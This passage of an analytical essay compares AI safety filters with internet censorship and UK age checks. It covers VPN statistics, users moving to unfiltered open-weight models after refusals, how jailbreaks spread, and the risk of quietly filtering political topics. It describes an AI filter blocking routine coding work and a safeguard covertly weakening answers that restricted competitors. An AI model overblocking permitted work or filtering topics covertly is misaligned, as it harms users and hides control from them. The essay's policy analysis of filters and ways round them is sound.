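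Britain created a similar barrier on 25 July 2025, when sites had to start checking users' ages before showing pornography and some other harmful material. Users can get round the checks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be abroad. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the rules, has published two sets of estimates of daily VPN users.

| Ofcom's estimates | Before the checks | Peak | Latest figure |
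|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published in 2025 | About 650,000 | Over 1.4 million | About 900,000 (November 2025) |
| Published in July 2026 | 1.2 million | Not stated | 2.2 million |

The earlier estimates come from The Independent and, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, rest on data from the company Apptopia. The later ones come from RIA Novosti's *В Великобритании удвоился спрос на VPN* (2026), a Russian state news agency's report on Ofcom's findings. The starting points differ by a factor of almost two, so the two sets probably count different things, and figures can be compared only within each set. Both support a gateway effect, but the first shows a brief doubling that had shrunk to an increase of about 38% by November, while the second shows a lasting increase of about 83%.

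Many people complied with Britain's age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. Pornhub's visitor numbers fell by 31% between July and August, but this overstates how many people gave up pornography, because some had switched to a VPN and no longer appeared to be in Britain, and others had moved to different sites. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* reports that many pornography sites with checks lost traffic sharply while some without them gained it. On the first page of search results, 33% of Google's links and 54% of Bing's led to pornography sites without age checks or other protections.

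Switching sites also seems more common among children than using a VPN. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17, found that 10% had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, while 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid one. These figures are self-reported and include simple checks, such as entering a date of birth, but they suggest that people often avoid a barrier by going somewhere without one.

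### Is demand for blocked AI help elastic?

Whether these findings apply to AI filters depends partly on how much users want the blocked help. Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's wireless network out of curiosity will often give up after a refusal. The experiments with warnings on a fake pornography site support this, though many men ignored the warning. Someone with a deadline or a serious plan is much less likely to give up. Hugging Face's security team, for example, switched to an open-weight model after meeting refusals during the July attack.

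A sudden restriction on ordinary work could produce a gateway effect for AI too. Anthropic's June update to Fable 5's cyber filter flagged more routine coding requests, and a programmer in the middle of a project has as much reason to look for a way round as an Instagram user did. If that programmer sets up an open-weight model to finish the job, they can also remove its safeguards on every subject, including biology. Some people do switch, like the engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 after Claude Code stopped his work, but a few such cases aren't enough to tell how common this is.

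This gives a developer another reason to keep the safety margin from blocking everyday work, and to introduce new restrictions gradually where the risk allows. A fallback also gives users less reason to get round a restriction. Chinese users had Sina Weibo, a domestic service similar to Twitter, and a programmer who gets an adequate answer from an older Claude model has less reason to install something else.

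### Where blocked users go

A close substitute affects a censor and an AI developer differently. Weibo is also censored, so users who settle for it remain under the Chinese government's control, whereas users who settle for an open-weight model may get the same harmful help with no filter at all. When s is high, few people will bother to attack the filter, so it may look very robust even though it prevents little harm. A developer that sees fewer jailbreak attempts should therefore check whether attackers have moved to other models before concluding that they have given up.

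The filter on a leading model can keep from attackers only what they cannot get from less protected models. For some security tasks, that appears to be very little. Open-weight models found the flaws in the Amazon report and analysed the Hugging Face attack, but these successes are only weak evidence that they could do harder tasks, such as writing a new exploit for a well-defended system. Attackers can also use closed models that are easy to jailbreak, such as Grok 4.5.

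How long the gap lasts matters as well as how large it is. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match the leading model at finding a certain kind of software flaw, and software companies need two months to find and fix those flaws with the leading model's help. The filter then gives verified defenders enough time to finish the repairs before attackers have the same ability. If open models catch up in one month, attackers will have it before the repairs are finished. An average lag across general benchmarks can mislead, because the gap may be short for finding flaws and much longer for exploiting them, or the reverse.

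Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill, which will put off many casual users. But companies also host such models and charge by the request, as with the version of GLM 5.3 that the engineer used, so getting access can be as easy as opening an account.

### Harm from the many and from the few

The Great Firewall can succeed even if a few million people cross it with VPNs every day, as long as most people do not. According to *Censored*, its political value lies in separating sceptical, well-informed people from the wider public whose support they would need. By contrast, a person building a biological weapon does not need public support, so one success may be enough to cause a disaster.

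In an invented example, 10,000 people want harmful help, of whom 9,900 are casual and 100 are determined. A barrier that stops 90% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones stops 8,920 people, or about 89% of the total.

| | Mass, low-severity misuse | Rare, catastrophic misuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm if a casual user succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| Harm if a determined user succeeds | 5 | 100,000 |
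| Share of people stopped | 89% | 89% |
| Share of harm prevented | 86% | 10% |

Roberts's argument applies well to mass misuse, such as harassment or crude scams by amateurs. A cheap, mild filter can prevent most of the harm even if everyone knows it can be got round, and making it much harder to break would add little. The benefit is smaller if people can turn to substitutes. If half of the people the filter stops in each group get the same help from an unfiltered model, it prevents 43% of the harm instead of 86%. The argument also depends on the harm coming from many people acting separately. One organised fraud operation can send millions of messages, so it belongs with the determined users even though each message does little damage.

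Friction alone is not enough to prevent catastrophic misuse. The filter has to be difficult and slow to get round even for determined users, so the hours that expert red-teamers need are more informative than the share of ordinary users who give up. The 10% in the table is still worth having, and friction can achieve more against projects with many steps. But a developer should not take a large fall in blocked requests as evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen by a similar amount.

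A barrier also has to demand effort from each person who gets round it. The one successful high-risk attack on Anthropic's newest published filter took 30 hours. If its finder shared it and 10,000 people used it, that would average about 11 seconds per person, plus the time to copy it. Methods of evasion do spread this way. In the BMG survey, half of the children who had got past an age check had learned how from friends their own age. Political knowledge spread more slowly in Chen and Yang's experiment. When a student who actively read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. A jailbreak probably spreads more like a way past an age check, because people can copy the exact wording without understanding it. Updating filters quickly therefore matters even if each new jailbreak takes a lot of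 work to find.

### The danger of quiet control

A small barrier that most people don't notice is useful to a government that wants to suppress dissent. Roberts reports that only half of Chinese internet users knew that the Firewall existed, and that people who run into censorship may mistake it for a technical fault. People who recognise censorship often become angry. In an experiment that simulated blocked web pages, those who saw an explicit notice were more likely to keep looking for information on the subject and less likely to support internet regulation. A barrier that goes unnoticed avoids this backlash, so a government can keep using it against the wishes of many of the people it affects.

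Friction can change what people believe without punishing anyone. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of Chen and Yang's experiment, reports that students newly exposed to uncensored information had 21.3% less trust in the government than those who were not. Friction also makes dissenters easier to find. According to Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, VPN users in China tend to be young, educated and interested in international politics, a group the state has reason to watch.

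An AI filter could serve the same purpose. Probes are cheap to run and can learn simple concepts from a few examples, so adding a political topic might take little money or time. A government could order providers to filter a topic, much as China makes websites police their own users. A provider could also filter one for its own reasons. The safeguard that briefly weakened Fable 5's answers on AI development in June 2026 was a form of quiet friction, and it restricted Anthropic's competitors.

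Roberts calls the Firewall a regressive tax because people with more money and education can avoid it more easily. Verification programmes can similarly favour established institutions, which qualify more easily than volunteers or small activist groups. Barriers do further harm if they discourage people from asking lawful questions.

Defenders of AI filters can reply that blocking help with biological weapons is very different from blocking political news, and that users who object can choose another provider. Being able to switch does protect users from political control, but attackers can do the same to avoid the filter. If governments banned open-weight models or required the same filter everywhere, filters would be more effective against catastrophic misuse, but whoever controlled the list of blocked subjects would have far more power. How much of this power to accept depends on how likely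 one thinks a catastrophe is and how far one trusts the institutions that would hold it.

Governments can also choose how far to pursue people who get round a barrier. China made VPNs harder to use, whereas Britain has made platforms responsible for detecting and stopping underage users who try to get round the barrier, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*. The British approach leaves VPNs available for other purposes but gives platforms a reason to collect more information about their users.

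Several safeguards would make political use of a filter harder to hide. Roberts recommended that the US government draw attention to the costs of Chinese censorship and support research to measure them. An AI developer could likewise publish how many lawful requests its filter blocks and on which subjects. It could also publish the complete list of blocked categories, announce every change, and let an outside body hear appeals and inspect the classifier constitution. Publishing the categories gives attackers little help because they can learn them from a few refusals.

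These measures depend on the developer's honesty unless outsiders can check them. Researchers could test an AI filter much as King and colleagues tested Chinese websites, by submitting lawful questions about politics, religion or labour disputes and recording which ones it blocks. This works much better if every block produces a notice, so a developer has to accept that attackers can use the notices too. None of this would stop a government that can order a provider to keep a new category of blocked content secret. Preventing that would take a law against such orders and courts willing to enforce it.
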